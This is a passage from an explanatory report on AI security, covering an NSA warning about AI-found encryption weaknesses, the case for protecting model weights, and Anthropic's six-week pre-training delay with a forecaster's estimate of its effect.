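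The report came in the same week that the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threatened widely used encryption. Faisal notes that a hostile state could benefit by stealing those discoveries or making them itself. Stolen weights might help it make them, because a state that has the model may be able to repeat the search even if the company keeps the discovery secret. The published attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000 at customer prices. If a model can find valuable secrets by thinking for a long time, its developer has to protect the weights as well as the results.

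Four days before the Financial Times story, Anthropic announced that it would spend time as well as money on the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

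Six weeks is much shorter than RAND's five years, and some of the time is for alignment. But the delay lets Anthropic strengthen its defences before the new weights exist, the only time it can be sure nobody has taken a copy. The delay may also slow the company very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
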